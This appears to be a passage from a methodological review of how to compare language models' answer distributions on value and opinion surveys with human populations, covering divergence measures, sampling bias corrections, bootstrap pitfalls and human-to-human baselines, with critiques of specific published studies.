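Suppose a coin toss decides whether you see one answer from a person or one from the model. As DeDeo and colleagues explain, JS is the amount by which that answer reduces your uncertainty about its source. Its maximum is therefore one bit, or $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats. The square root of JS, called the *Jensen-Shannon distance*, satisfies the triangle inequality (going from one distribution to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly), so many researchers prefer to report it.

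Readers need to check whether a paper reports the divergence or the distance, and which logarithm it uses. For A, the divergence is 0.31 nats (natural logarithm) or 0.44 bits (base 2), and the corresponding distances are 0.55 and 0.67. The name given to the measure is not always reliable. Libovický calls the measure in one of the earlier studies a divergence in his text and a distance in the notes to his table.

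*Wasserstein-1 distance* is for answers with an order. Let $P_i$ be the share of people who choose answer $i$ or a lower one, and $Q_i$ the same share for the model. Then

$$W_1 = \sum_{i=1}^{k-1} |P_i - Q_i|$$

for $k$ answers one step apart. This is the average number of steps that answers must move to turn one distribution into the other. To get from the humans to A, 40% move up one step, 15% move down one and 10% move down two, which makes 0.75. The result is 0.50 for B and 0.60 for C. (The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest of these same gaps.)

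The gap between means is the sum of the same cumulative differences with their signs kept. For B and C, all the differences have the same sign, so $W_1$ equals the gap between means. For A, they are 0.40, −0.25 and −0.10, which almost cancel, and this is the only reason A looked so good at the start.

Chi-square divergence, $\sum_i (q_i - p_i)^2/p_i$, is the population version of the chi-square test statistic. All the results follow, in nats for measures that use a logarithm.

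| Distance from humans | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between means | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Total variation | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| KL, humans to model | infinite | 0.131 | 0.167 |
| KL, model to humans | 1.05 | 0.128 | 0.191 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.307 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.554 | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Wasserstein-1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Chi-square | 1.86 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

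### Order, empty categories and direction

| Measure | Uses the order of answers | Fails on empty categories | Depends on direction | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared difference | through the numerical codes | no | no | 0 to 1 after rescaling |
| Total variation | no | no | no | 0 to 1 |
| Kullback-Leibler | no | yes | yes | 0 to infinity |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | no | no | no | 0 to 0.69 nats |
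| Wasserstein-1 | yes | no | no | 0 to $k-1$ steps |
| Chi-square | no | yes | yes | 0 to infinity |

KL divergence is infinite when an answer has zero probability in the second distribution but not in the first. Chi-square has the same problem when an answer has zero probability in the distribution in the denominator but not in the other.

B and C both differ from the humans by 20% of answers. B moves half of that 20% to answer 3 and half to answer 4, while C moves all of it to answer 4. Total variation is the same for both, but Wasserstein-1 is larger for C. KL, Jensen-Shannon and chi-square ignore the order of the answers, and they are larger for C only because C triples the share of the rarest answer. Suppose that people choose all four answers equally often, and that one model moves 20% of the answers from 1 to 2 while another moves 20% from 1 to 4. Jensen-Shannon is then identical for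 the two models, while Wasserstein-1 is 0.20 for the first and 0.60 for the second.

Wasserstein-1 is worth reporting because the order of the answers matters on most survey scales. *Inference for empirical Wasserstein distances on finite spaces* (Sommerfeld and Munk, 2016) defines it with a "ground distance" that sets how far apart every two categories are, and the formula above treats all adjacent categories as equally far apart. On the national pride question, moving from "very proud" to "quite proud" then counts as much as moving from "quite proud" to "not very proud", which nobody has established. The answers to a question about which qualities children should learn have no natural order, so total variation or Jensen-Shannon is the better choice for that question.

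Wasserstein-1 can reach 9 on a ten-point item but only 3 on a four-point one, so a researcher who averages over items with scales of different lengths should first divide each distance by $k-1$. Merging categories also changes the results. If we combine answers 1 and 2 into "agree" and answers 3 and 4 into "disagree", total variation for A falls from 0.65 to 0.25, while B and C stay at 0.20 and become identical to each other. Merging can never increase Jensen-Shannon divergence either. DeDeo and colleagues write the divergence over the full set of categories as the divergence after merging plus a nonnegative weighted term for the differences within the merged group. A distance on a four-point item is therefore not comparable with one on a yes-or-no version of the same question.

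The right measure depends on the purpose. A researcher whose hypothesis is about means can use the gap between means, but A's gap of 0.05 does not show that its answers match the population's. One measure is also not a reliable substitute for another. Libovický found only a weak correlation between mean squared difference and KL on World Values Survey questions.

### Why estimated distances exceed zero

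The shares so far have been exact, but in practice the researcher estimates the model's shares from a limited number of runs and the human shares from a survey. Two samples from the same distribution will almost never have identical shares, and because a distance can't be negative, any chance difference between them raises the estimated distance above its true value of zero. Averaging over many studies doesn't remove this upward error, although it does cancel chance errors in a mean.

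Mean squared difference is the simplest case. If the true means are equal, the expected squared difference is the variance of the model's mean plus the variance of the human mean. In the example, the human answers, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, have a variance of 0.105. If the model's answers varied as much, ten runs would give an expected squared difference of about 0.0105 from sampling noise alone, which is larger than Libovický's figure of 0.009 for the difference between American and British respondents.

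For KL, suppose that the model's true shares equal the known human shares $p_i$, and that $n$ runs give estimates $\hat{q}_i$. Expanding the logarithm for small errors leaves a sum of squares:

$$D(\hat{q}\,\|\,p) \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{(\hat{q}_i - p_i)^2}{p_i}$$

The expected value of $(\hat{q}_i - p_i)^2$ is the variance of an estimated share, $p_i(1-p_i)/n$. Dividing by $p_i$ leaves $(1-p_i)/n$, and since the $k$ shares add up to 1, the sum over all categories is $(k-1)/n$. Hence

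$$E[D] \approx \frac{k-1}{2n}$$

Bhatt and Pensia (2021), in *Sharp Concentration Inequalities for the Centered Relative Entropy*, state that as $n$ grows, $2nD$ approaches a chi-square distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom, which has a mean of $k-1$. The approximate distribution of $D$ therefore depends only on the number of categories and the number of runs, not on the shape of the human distribution.

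This result holds for KL from model to humans. In the other direction, the estimate is infinite whenever the runs miss an answer that people use. If ten answers are equally likely, 20 runs miss at least one of them 79% of the time.

The same expansion for Jensen-Shannon has a factor of 1/8 instead of 1/2, because each distribution is only half as far from the average as from the other distribution, and halving a gap divides its square by four. With $n$ runs and $m$ people, both samples contribute noise:

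$$JS \approx \frac{1}{8}\sum_i \frac{(\hat{q}_i - \hat{p}_i)^2}{p_i}, \qquad E[JS] \approx \frac{k-1}{8}\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{m}\right)$$

When the two samples are the same size, we can also check this formula using entropy. Entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, measures how spread out a distribution is, and JS equals the entropy of the average distribution minus the average of the two entropies. According to *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026), the entropy of a sample of $n$ answers is too low by about $(k-1)/2n$. The average distribution is based on $2n$ answers, so its entropy is too low by half as much. JS is therefore too high by about $(k-1)/4n$, which matches the formula for $m = n$.

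Now take a ten-point item and the 2,596 respondents of the American survey. A model that answers exactly as Americans do, asked 20 times, has an expected divergence of

$$\frac{9}{8}\left(\frac{1}{20} + \frac{1}{2596}\right) \approx 0.057$$

and so a Jensen-Shannon distance near 0.24. That is larger than the true distance of model C in the four-point example, and it comes from a model with no difference at all. With 100 runs the distance is still near 0.11. Almost all the noise comes from the runs. If weighting and clustering cut the survey's effective size in half, the expected divergence for 20 runs would still be 0.057.

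Both formulas are rough when the expected counts are small, and they can be too high or too low. If all ten answers are equally popular, the exact expected Jensen-Shannon divergence for 20 runs is about 0.075, a third more than the formula gives. If 91% of people give one answer and 1% give each of the other nine, it is about 0.04, less than the formula gives. For KL from model to humans, the formula gives 0.225, and the exact value with equally popular answers is 0.26. *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions* (Mardia, Jiao and colleagues, 2018) cites an upper bound that holds for any number of runs, $\ln(1 + (k-1)/n)$, which is 0.37 here. It also cites a lower bound slightly above $(k-1)/2n$, but that bound applies only when the answers are equally popular and there are at least 15 runs per category, or 150 for a ten-point item.

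Other measures also average above zero when there is no true difference. With ten equally popular answers and 20 runs, total variation averages about 0.26 and Wasserstein-1 about 0.68 of a scale step. Like the Jensen-Shannon distance, these averages fall in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of runs, so halving them takes four times as many runs.

### Null distributions, corrections and equal samples

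The most reliable remedy is to find out what distances arise when the model and the population do not differ. In a simulation, the researcher treats the human shares as the truth, draws 20 artificial runs and 2,596 artificial respondents from them, calculates the distance between the two samples, and repeats this a few thousand times. The resulting *null distribution* shows how often chance alone produces a distance as large as the observed one. A permutation test instead builds the null distribution from the real answers, by repeatedly shuffling which are labelled as the model's and which as human. Both methods work with any measure that stays finite, and neither depends on the approximations above.

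For a quick estimate, the researcher can divide 8 times JS by $(1/n + 1/m)$ and compare the result with a chi-square distribution on $k-1$ degrees of freedom. On the ten-point item, 5% of distances would exceed about 0.33 by chance with 20 runs, and 5% would exceed about 0.15 with 100 runs. So a study with 20 runs per question can't distinguish a Jensen-Shannon distance of 0.3 on a single item from no difference.

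Shuffled responses can also be used to estimate chance agreement. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, a study of simulated computer-security experts, compares randomly permuted responses to find how much agreement the questionnaire would produce if the answers were unrelated. A model that exceeds this baseline may still be far from the human distribution. To test for a difference, the researcher needs the null distribution for the case where the model and people answer alike.

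The second remedy is to subtract the expected bias. For the ten-point item with 20 runs, this reduces an observed divergence of 0.10 to 0.043, and the distance from 0.32 to 0.21. The subtraction has to come before the square root because the formula gives the bias in the divergence. If the corrected value is negative, the data show no detectable difference. Averages over many items should include the negative values, because replacing them with zero would bring back part of the bias.

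The formula assumes no true difference, and the bias is not quite the same elsewhere. DeDeo and colleagues estimate it from the data instead, with the *bootstrap*, which means resampling the data with replacement and recalculating the result each time:

$$JS_{\text{corrected}} = 2\,\widehat{JS} - \text{average of the resampled } JS$$

The bootstrap assumes that resampled data relate to the observed data roughly as the observed data relate to the truth. If resampling raises the divergence by 0.05 on average, then the original sampling probably raised it by about 0.05 too. DeDeo and colleagues recommend the bootstrap when there are at least as many observations as categories. No such correction is exact, because the researcher calculates it from the same imperfect shares. *Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions* (2016) discusses avoiding this problem by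 splitting the sample and using one part for the estimate and the other for the correction.

When the goal is only to rank models, equal sample sizes remove much of the problem. If two models both answer exactly as Americans do, but one is run 20 times and the other 100, their expected distances are about 0.24 and 0.11. The second model would rank well ahead only because of its larger sample. The researcher can collect equal numbers of runs, or repeatedly draw 20 of the 100 and average the resulting distances.

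Equal sample sizes don't remove the bias completely, because noise also depends on how much a model's answers vary. Model A always answers 2, so its estimated shares are exact after a single run, whereas B's and C's remain noisy. Ranking models that differ this much therefore also requires bias correction, as does ranking countries by their distance from one model. When the researcher reads the answer probabilities directly, only the human samples add noise. On a ten-point item, this noise adds about 0.03 to the distance for the 1,200 Czech respondents and about 0.02 for the 3,036 respondents in China.

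### Bootstrap intervals near zero

The bootstrap can also produce a confidence interval for the distance. The researcher resamples the runs and the respondents separately, recalculates the distance a thousand times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. This can work well when the distance is large, but when the true distance is near zero, the interval is too high and suggests a difference that may not exist.

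In the earlier example, a model answers a ten-point item 20 times and has the same answer distribution as Americans. Its observed Jensen-Shannon divergence is around 0.057, all of it noise. Resampling treats the noisy shares as the true ones and adds about as much noise again, so the resampled divergences average roughly 0.11. The observed value is among the lowest of them, and the true value, zero, is below practically all of them. The interval therefore excludes zero, as it would almost every time with any model, so this is not evidence of a difference, although a reader will naturally take it as such.

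For Wasserstein distances, Sommerfeld and Munk prove that this naive bootstrap doesn't converge to the right distribution as the sample grows. It fails because the formula contains an absolute value, which has a kink at zero, where the standard bootstrap theory requires a smooth function. The result also covers total variation, which is the Wasserstein distance when all categories are one unit apart. On an ordered scale, there is a kink wherever the two cumulative shares are equal, so the interval can be wrong even when the total distance is well above zero.

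Two changes repair it. Resampling fewer observations than the data contain (say 200 of 2,000, with the fraction shrinking as samples grow) gives the correct limit, as Sommerfeld and Munk show, but this is little help with only 20 runs. To test for no difference, the researcher can pool the two samples and draw both resampled groups from the pool, so that the resampling assumes the null hypothesis. *Limit distribution theory for smooth p-Wasserstein distances* (2022) uses pooled resampling for a smoothed version of the distance and proves that it works there. An interval is still useful when the distance is far above zero and the question is how large the difference is.

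### The same answers under two measures

In one experiment in the security study, the choice of distance measure changed the conclusion. Six models each simulated a group of practitioners ten times, answering an earlier survey about security alarms whose published results came from 20 people. The simulated distributions were close to the human ones by Jensen-Shannon divergence, but much farther away by chi-square for most of the models, and the ranking of the models also changed markedly.

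The study's explanation is that the models reproduced the general shape of the answers but gave too much weight to rare options, which chi-square penalises heavily. Chi-square does penalise such errors more heavily than Jensen-Shannon. If a model overstates an option's share by ten percentage points, the error counts ten times as much in chi-square for an option that 5% of people chose as for one that 50% chose. In Jensen-Shannon, it counts just under six times as much.

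Part of the contrast, though, comes from the scales. The study reports $1 - JS$ for one measure and $1/(1+\chi^2)$ for the other. For small differences, chi-square is about eight times JS, so the second score will be lower for any imperfect model, whatever kind of error it makes. Model B from the four-point example scores 0.97 on the first scale and 0.79 on the second, and model C scores 0.96 and 0.67. The scales explain the changed ranking less easily, because they don't change the order of the models on a single question, although averaging over questions could shift it somewhat. The changed ranking is therefore better evidence than the size of the scores that the two measures picked up different errors.

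The human reference sample is also very small, at 20 practitioners. An option chosen by one person has a share of 5%. If one more person had chosen it, the share would be 10%, and the chi-square penalty for overstating it would be less than half as large. If nobody chose an option, chi-square is infinite for any model that gives it some weight, unless the researcher merges or drops the category. Even a model that matched the whole profession perfectly would differ from these 20 people, and its expected scores on a question with five options would be about 0.98 and 0.83.

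The study's other comparison used annual industry surveys from 2017 to 2025, and there the models were far from the practitioners by Jensen-Shannon divergence too. The favourable result therefore came from only one survey and one measure, and a paper reporting only that combination would have concluded that the models could stand in for practitioners.

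## Studies that compare whole answer distributions

Surveys of values usually question a thousand or more people in each country, which makes them a stronger reference than twenty respondents. With samples of that size, researchers can measure the distance between a model's answers and a population's on each question, then average the distances. To judge whether an average distance of 0.3 is large, we need to know how far apart two samples of people are on the same measure.

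### Two studies from 2023

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) uses a dataset called OpinionQA, made up of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Each poll had thousands of respondents, so the researchers could calculate weighted answer distributions for the American public and for 60 groups within it, such as Democrats, widowed people and Mormons. They compared these with the answer distributions of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Four were base models, trained only to continue internet text, and the other five had been trained further to give answers closer to what people want.

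The main test assigned no persona. Each model received a question with lettered options, and the researchers read the probability of each letter, dropped the refusal option and rescaled the rest to sum to one. Their score for two distributions $D_1$ and $D_2$ is

$$A(D_1, D_2) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{W_1(D_1(q), D_2(q))}{N_q - 1}\right)$$

where $Q$ is the set of questions and $N_q$ is the number of answers to question $q$. Identical distributions score 1. These are the scores of three OpenAI models against Americans of different political views:

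| | ada (base) | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.810 | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.791 | 0.768 | 0.711 |

The two base models are closest to moderates, and text-davinci-003, which had the further training, is closest to liberals. But text-davinci-003 matches every group, including liberals, less closely than the base models do. Santurkar and colleagues attribute this to the model typically giving a single option more than 99% of the probability.

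Such concentration lowers a model's score. On the four-option question used earlier to compare distance measures, model A, which always gives answer 2, scores 0.75, while a model that ignored the question and spread its answers evenly would score 0.82. A model can therefore score high without having a clear answer, which may partly explain why ada, the smaller of the two OpenAI base models, does best in the table.

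To separate each group's typical answer from the spread of its answers, the researchers also sharpened the group's distribution, shifting more of it onto the most popular answer. The answers of text-davinci-003 were close to the sharpened distributions for liberals and moderates, which means the model roughly matched those groups' typical answers but reproduced almost none of their disagreement.

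A separate test asked models to answer 500 contentious questions as members of 22 different groups. Most models moved somewhat closer to the group they were playing, although the differences between groups remained. For each question, the test kept the best result from three persona prompts, while the default condition had only one prompt. Keeping the best of three would have looked like an improvement even if the prompts had only shifted the answers at random, so part of the gain may be an artefact.

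Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the design from American groups to countries. Their collection, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,203 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. They tested one model from Anthropic, and scored its similarity to country $c$ as

$$S_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{q=1}^{n}\left(1 - \text{JS distance}(P_m(q), P_c(q))\right)$$

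where $P_m(q)$ is the model's distribution on question $q$, and $P_c(q)$ is the share of the country's respondents who chose each option. The formula counts respondents without survey weights. It can also use only the questions that people in a country actually answered, so two countries' scores may come from different sets of questions.

By default, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When asked how someone from a particular country would respond, the model gave answers most similar to those of people in that country. Asking the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not have this effect.

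A model can resemble a country's population on average and still differ widely from it on single questions. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.08% of Russians chose it. The gap with Americans was about 40 percentage points, even though the United States was one of the countries the model most resembled overall. The model called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable 0.8% of the time by default and 73.9% of the time when asked how a Russian would respond. About 31% of Russians gave that answer, so the country prompt overshot and left the model further from them on that option than it was by default.

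Neither paper's main text gives confidence intervals for its scores. Both teams read the models' answer probabilities directly, so there was no sampling noise from repeated runs, and survey samples of this size add little noise. The remaining uncertainty comes mostly from which questions were asked. The gap in the table between liberals (0.721) and very liberal people (0.711) is an average over questions, some of which must favour one group and some the other. Without the spread of those differences, a reader can't tell whether the order would hold on another set of questions.

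### One answer against many people

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, applied the design to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They used 101 World Values Survey questions and 13 country samples in seven interview languages, including samples from Egypt, Jordan, Mexico and China. Each question came in four versions: with no country named, with the user's country stated ("I am from Kenya"), with a persona ("Answer as if you are from Kenya"), and as a forecast of how someone from Kenya would answer. They measured distance on a scale from 0 to 1, using normalised Wasserstein distance for ordered answers and total variation for the rest.

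| Average distance from people | No country named | User's country | Persona | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.341 | 0.336 | 0.313 | 0.270 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.319 | 0.292 | 0.291 | 0.293 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.348 | 0.324 | 0.309 | 0.291 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.345 | 0.324 | 0.297 | 0.283 |

The study has 21,008 rows of answers, one for each combination of question, country, model and version. It therefore measures the distance between a single model answer and the whole distribution of human answers, and that distance cannot be zero unless all the people gave the same answer.

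In the four-option example, Model A is on average 0.75 steps from people's answers, or 0.25 after normalising. A single answer drawn from a model with the same answer distribution as people would be 1.04 steps away on average, or about 0.35, so the model with the correct distribution gets the worse result. The example is invented, so its resemblance to the first column of the table is a coincidence. Still, the table's distances could not distinguish a model that reproduces people's disagreement from one that is wrong.

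Comparing the three versions that name a country is more informative because they share the same human distribution, whereas for the version that names no country, the researchers used everyone interviewed in that language, whatever their country. Forecasts came closer to the human distribution than personas in all 13 samples for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, in 11 for Qwen and in 7 for Claude. If the two versions were equally good and the samples independent, 13 out of 13 in either direction would happen about once in 4,000 tries. The samples are not independent, since they share questions and several share a language, but chance is still an unlikely explanation for GPT-5.4 and Gemini. The scoring may explain part of the forecasts' advantage, because a one-answer distance rewards the typical answer. A good forecast gives that answer, while a model that convincingly played one random Kenyan would score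 worse.

Gemini's average is also harder to compare because it covers a different set of questions and countries. The model gave a usable answer to only 79.0% of the forecasting questions, compared with 96.7% for GPT-5.4, and its refusals were concentrated in Arabic. Wedgwood and colleagues report no repeat runs or uncertainty intervals.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested four models with the demographic profiles of real survey respondents, about 100 for each question. The respondents came from the American General Social Survey (10 questions) and the World Values Survey (16 questions, 63 countries). Both prompts included a profile, but one asked the model to predict that person's answer and the other asked for the probability of every answer. Each prompt ran twice. The table shows the lowest and highest average Jensen-Shannon divergence from the human distribution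 among the four models, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Single answer | Distribution |
|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey | 0.056 to 0.090 | 0.011 to 0.023 |
| World Values Survey | 0.23 to 0.38 | 0.037 to 0.046 |

(The last range leaves out Llama 3.1 8B because 85% of its replies there were invalid.) With about 90 respondents per question and ten possible answers, sampling noise would add roughly 0.02, which is far too little to explain the contrast.

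Much of the contrast could come from the task itself. If 60% of people in every demographic group would say yes to some question, the best prediction for each individual is yes, so a perfect predictor predicts yes every time. Its pooled answers have a divergence of 0.24 from the human distribution, even though it made no avoidable mistake. A large divergence under the single-answer prompt therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks information about how opinions are distributed.

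The distribution prompt fixes this for simulated respondents, but it doesn't help with the default comparison, because even a correct estimate of how Americans divide on abortion doesn't show the model's own answer.

The studies also differ in the uncertainty they report. The last row of the next table is the shopping study with 52 respondent profiles.

| Study | Use of personas | Model's answers | Uncertainty reported |
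|---|---|---|---|
| Santurkar and colleagues | only in a separate test | probabilities | none in the main text |
| Durmus and colleagues | none, but some forecasts for a named country | probabilities | none in the main text |
| Wedgwood and colleagues | one version of four | one per question | none |
| Chen and colleagues | throughout | two runs per prompt | bootstrap intervals for accuracy, none for the divergences |
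| *Beyond Averages* | throughout | five runs per profile and promotion | bootstrap intervals over the 12 promotions |

### The human-to-human baseline

A human-to-human baseline is the distance between two sets of human answers, measured with the same formula used to compare the model's answers with people's. How to interpret it depends on where the two sets come from.

| Baseline | Why the two sets of human answers differ |
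|---|---|
| Two halves of one sample | chance |
| A repeated survey | chance, new recruits, a later date |
| Two groups or countries | chance and real differences of opinion |
| A pooled distribution and one of its parts | chance and whatever is particular to that part |

The strictest baseline is the distance between two halves of the same human sample. If we split the 2,596 American respondents at random, the two halves should differ by a Jensen-Shannon distance of about 0.04 on a ten-point item. A model with a distance of 0.3, calculated from its exact answer probabilities, is clearly further from Americans than the two halves are from each other. For a model with only 20 runs, the fair baseline is instead the distance between 20 people from one half and everyone in the other half, which is the chance distance of about 0.24 calculated earlier.

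Chen and colleagues used the split to judge predictions instead of distances. From one half of the respondents, they built a lookup table of the most common answer for each demographic profile, and used it to predict the other half's answers. The table was right 58.9% of the time on the General Social Survey, and the best model did no better (a difference of −0.1 percentage points, 95% interval −2.8 to 2.2). On the World Values Survey, the table was right 38.8% of the time, and every model was 11 to 22 points worse. These results make the low divergences under the distribution prompt look less impressive, because a model can get the overall shares nearly right without correctly predicting who gives which answer.

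**Repeating the human survey** takes new fieldwork, so it is rarer. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026), 25 to 30 people rated each of 210 statements from 0 to 100. The statements concern likelihood, not values (given that a drought occurred, how likely is it that the crops perished?), but the procedure would work equally well for a value survey. Thirty new people then rated a random 30 of the statements, and the rank correlation between the old and new average ratings was .98. For a third group of 30 people, who read slightly different instructions, the correlation was .97.

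Those correlations show that people put the statements in almost the same order each time. They would be just as high if the new group had rated every statement ten points higher, so they don't measure how far apart the ratings are. To measure that, Kamath and colleagues calculated the Wasserstein distance between the old and new ratings of each statement, and compared it with the distance between the old ratings and 30 answers from each of eight models. The models were much further from the original raters than the new people were. Pooling all eight models' answers only partly closed this gap.

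The sample sizes in this comparison are nearly equal, as they should be. The remaining imbalance favours the models, because their answers varied less than people's and so chance inflated their distances less. As a second check, Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests found no significant difference between the old and new human ratings of any statement. But with about 30 people in each group, the cumulative shares would have to differ by about 0.36 to be significant, so the tests could miss sizeable differences.

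**Two groups or countries.** The gap between two human groups helps readers judge how large the gap between a model and a population is, but it doesn't test whether the model differs from the population, because the two groups already disagree with each other. Santurkar and colleagues found that on most topics, the models agreed with the American public about as well as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change. However, this compares an average over all kinds of questions with one of the most divisive topics in American politics.

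They also compared each of the 60 groups with the whole public, and every group was closer to it than any model was. This comparison gives the groups a head start, because each one is part of the public. If a group makes up a share $s$ of the population, then

$$W_1(\text{group}, \text{everyone}) = (1 - s)\,W_1(\text{group}, \text{everyone else})$$

Each group is closer to the public than to the people outside the group, because the public includes it. Women, at about half the population, are only half as far from the public as they are from men, but for a group that makes up 2% of the population, the reduction is negligible. The finding covers small groups as well as large ones, so this overlap can't explain it. The narrow distributions of models such as text-davinci-003 could explain part of it. People in every group disagree among themselves, so always giving one answer to a question adds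 to a model's distance from every group.

**A pooled distribution.** This baseline asks whether a model adds anything to what we would guess without it. *Beyond Averages* drew its 52 profiles from a Korean experiment of 2010 on instant noodles, whose data had never been published and so were unlikely to be in any model's training text. The participants saw 12 promotions and stated whether they would buy, which brand they would choose and how many packs they would take. The pooled baseline combines all the human answers and predicts that same distribution for every promotion. A second baseline predicts that everyone buys exactly the human average for that promotion. Here are the results for the number of packs, with two of the ten models:

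| | Average error in the mean | Average Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled human distribution | 0.582 | 0.641 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.425 | 1.467 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.726 | 1.810 |
| Everyone buys the human average | 0 | 2.665 |

None of the ten models beat the pooled distribution. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was more than twice as far from the human answers. Qwen3-VL-8B came closest on the means, yet three models had a smaller Wasserstein distance. The paper concludes that evaluating only the means can be misleading. The last row supports this most clearly, because its means are perfect but its distance is worse than that of most models. However, the models did not match the means well. Even the best of them had a larger error on the means than the pooled distribution, which ignores the promotion.

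The pooled distribution comes from the same 52 people whose answers it predicts, which gives it an advantage over a distribution from other people. Building it from half the participants and testing it on the other half would remove that advantage. The pooled distribution is also hard to beat because the promotions changed the human answers only modestly. Even so, five of the ten models beat it on the choice of brand, and the best reached a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.014, against 0.074 for the pooled distribution. The bootstrap intervals resample the promotions but not the people, so Gemini's interval of 1.25 to 1.70 leaves out the error from having only 52 participants.

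The paper's table is also inconsistent. A Wasserstein distance can never be smaller than the gap between the means, but the table reports a smaller one for two models (for Llama 3.2 11B, a distance of 1.669 and a gap of 2.098), so the two columns can't come from the same answers processed in the same way. I would not rely on small differences between the models, but the main result would change only if Gemini's distance fell by more than half.

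### Where a gap lies, and whether it depends on the wording

Because these studies keep the questions separate until the last step, they can show which topics a gap appears on as well as how large it is. text-davinci-003 was closest to liberals overall but closer to conservatives on religion. In the 13-country study, asking GPT-5.4 for a forecast brought its answers 0.187 closer to people's on religion and science, compared with 0.073 over all questions. Trust in institutions was much harder to forecast. GPT-5.4 predicted far more trust among Indians than Indian respondents reported, and missed the unusually high trust among Chinese respondents.

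The gap between simulated and human answers can also be small for a whole population but large for groups within it. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the variation in answers is associated with a demographic trait. Political views account for about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but for up to about 67% in the simulated answers. Comparing the pooled distributions would not reveal this, because exaggerated differences between left and right can cancel out.

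All these gaps were measured with particular wordings of the questions. To see how much wording might matter, Chen and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options on the General Social Survey, which should not change the meaning. The reversal changed 9.8% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's single answers and 10.8% of Claude Haiku 4.5's, while rerunning the same prompt changed only 1.1% and 2.6%. On the World Values Survey, the reversal changed 14.3% and 22.6%.

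An interval calculated from repeated runs would therefore miss most of this instability. Resampling the respondents or the questions would miss it too, because every resample contains the same wordings and option order. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with other prompt templates and with the options in a different order, and report that their results held. That is good evidence for their overall pattern across 1,498 questions, where shifts on single items can average out, but much weaker evidence about any one item, such as the 40-point gap between Anthropic's model and Americans on democracy and the economy, or about an index that combines only ten items.

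## Studies that compare index scores with countries and individuals

A researcher can use an index to plot a model on the same chart as a hundred countries. Such charts are easy to misread because each country's point averages people who differ widely, while a model's point comes from one system.

### Models on the cultural map

Tao and colleagues set the pattern with five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, all of them now old. Because the wording of the prompt could affect the answers, they used ten versions of it, replacing "average human being" with phrases such as "typical person" and "world citizen". They calculated a map position for each version and averaged the ten. (OpenAI discontinued GPT-3 early, so that model has only one version.) Their distance between model $m$ and country $c$ is a straight line on the map:

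$$d = \sqrt{(x_m - x_c)^2 + (y_m - y_c)^2}$$

By default, all five models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-3.5-turbo, for example, was 0.24 from Sweden and 5.14 from Jordan. Telling GPT-4o to answer as someone from each of the 107 countries reduced its average distance to them from 2.42 to 1.57 and brought it closer to 71% of them.

The paper reports p < 0.001 for the improvement in distance, using a signed-rank test that treats each country as one observation. It also reports p = 0.036 from a Kruskal-Wallis test comparing the default distances of GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o. The Kruskal-Wallis test assumes independent groups, but the same 107 countries appear in all three. If one model's point moved, all 107 of its distances would change together, so the comparison is based on three positions, not 321 separate observations.

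Neither test addresses whether GPT-4o differs from Finland. A rough calculation gives the precision of Finland's own position. If the component scores have a standard deviation of 1 across all respondents, which is the usual convention, the horizontal map scores have a standard deviation of 1.81. The average of 1,200 people then has a standard error of about 0.05, or 0.07 with a design effect of 2. GPT-4o was 0.20 from Finland and 0.21 from Andorra, so survey error alone could change which country is closer. Survey error of this size could not explain GPT-4o's distance of 4.10 from Jordan.

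*Which Humans?*, a study by Mohammad Atari and colleagues at Harvard, also found a Western tilt. According to MacAndrew (2026), in *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?*, the study correlated a model's survey answers with national averages for 65 nations and found the model most similar to Western societies. A correlation doesn't measure differences in the level of answers, so this result doesn't show how far the model's answers were from any country's. Nguyen and Ahmad describe another of the study's findings, that models' answers on psychological measures are outliers in cross-cultural data. Both findings can be true, because a model can be closer to Western countries than to any others and still lie outside the range of all countries.

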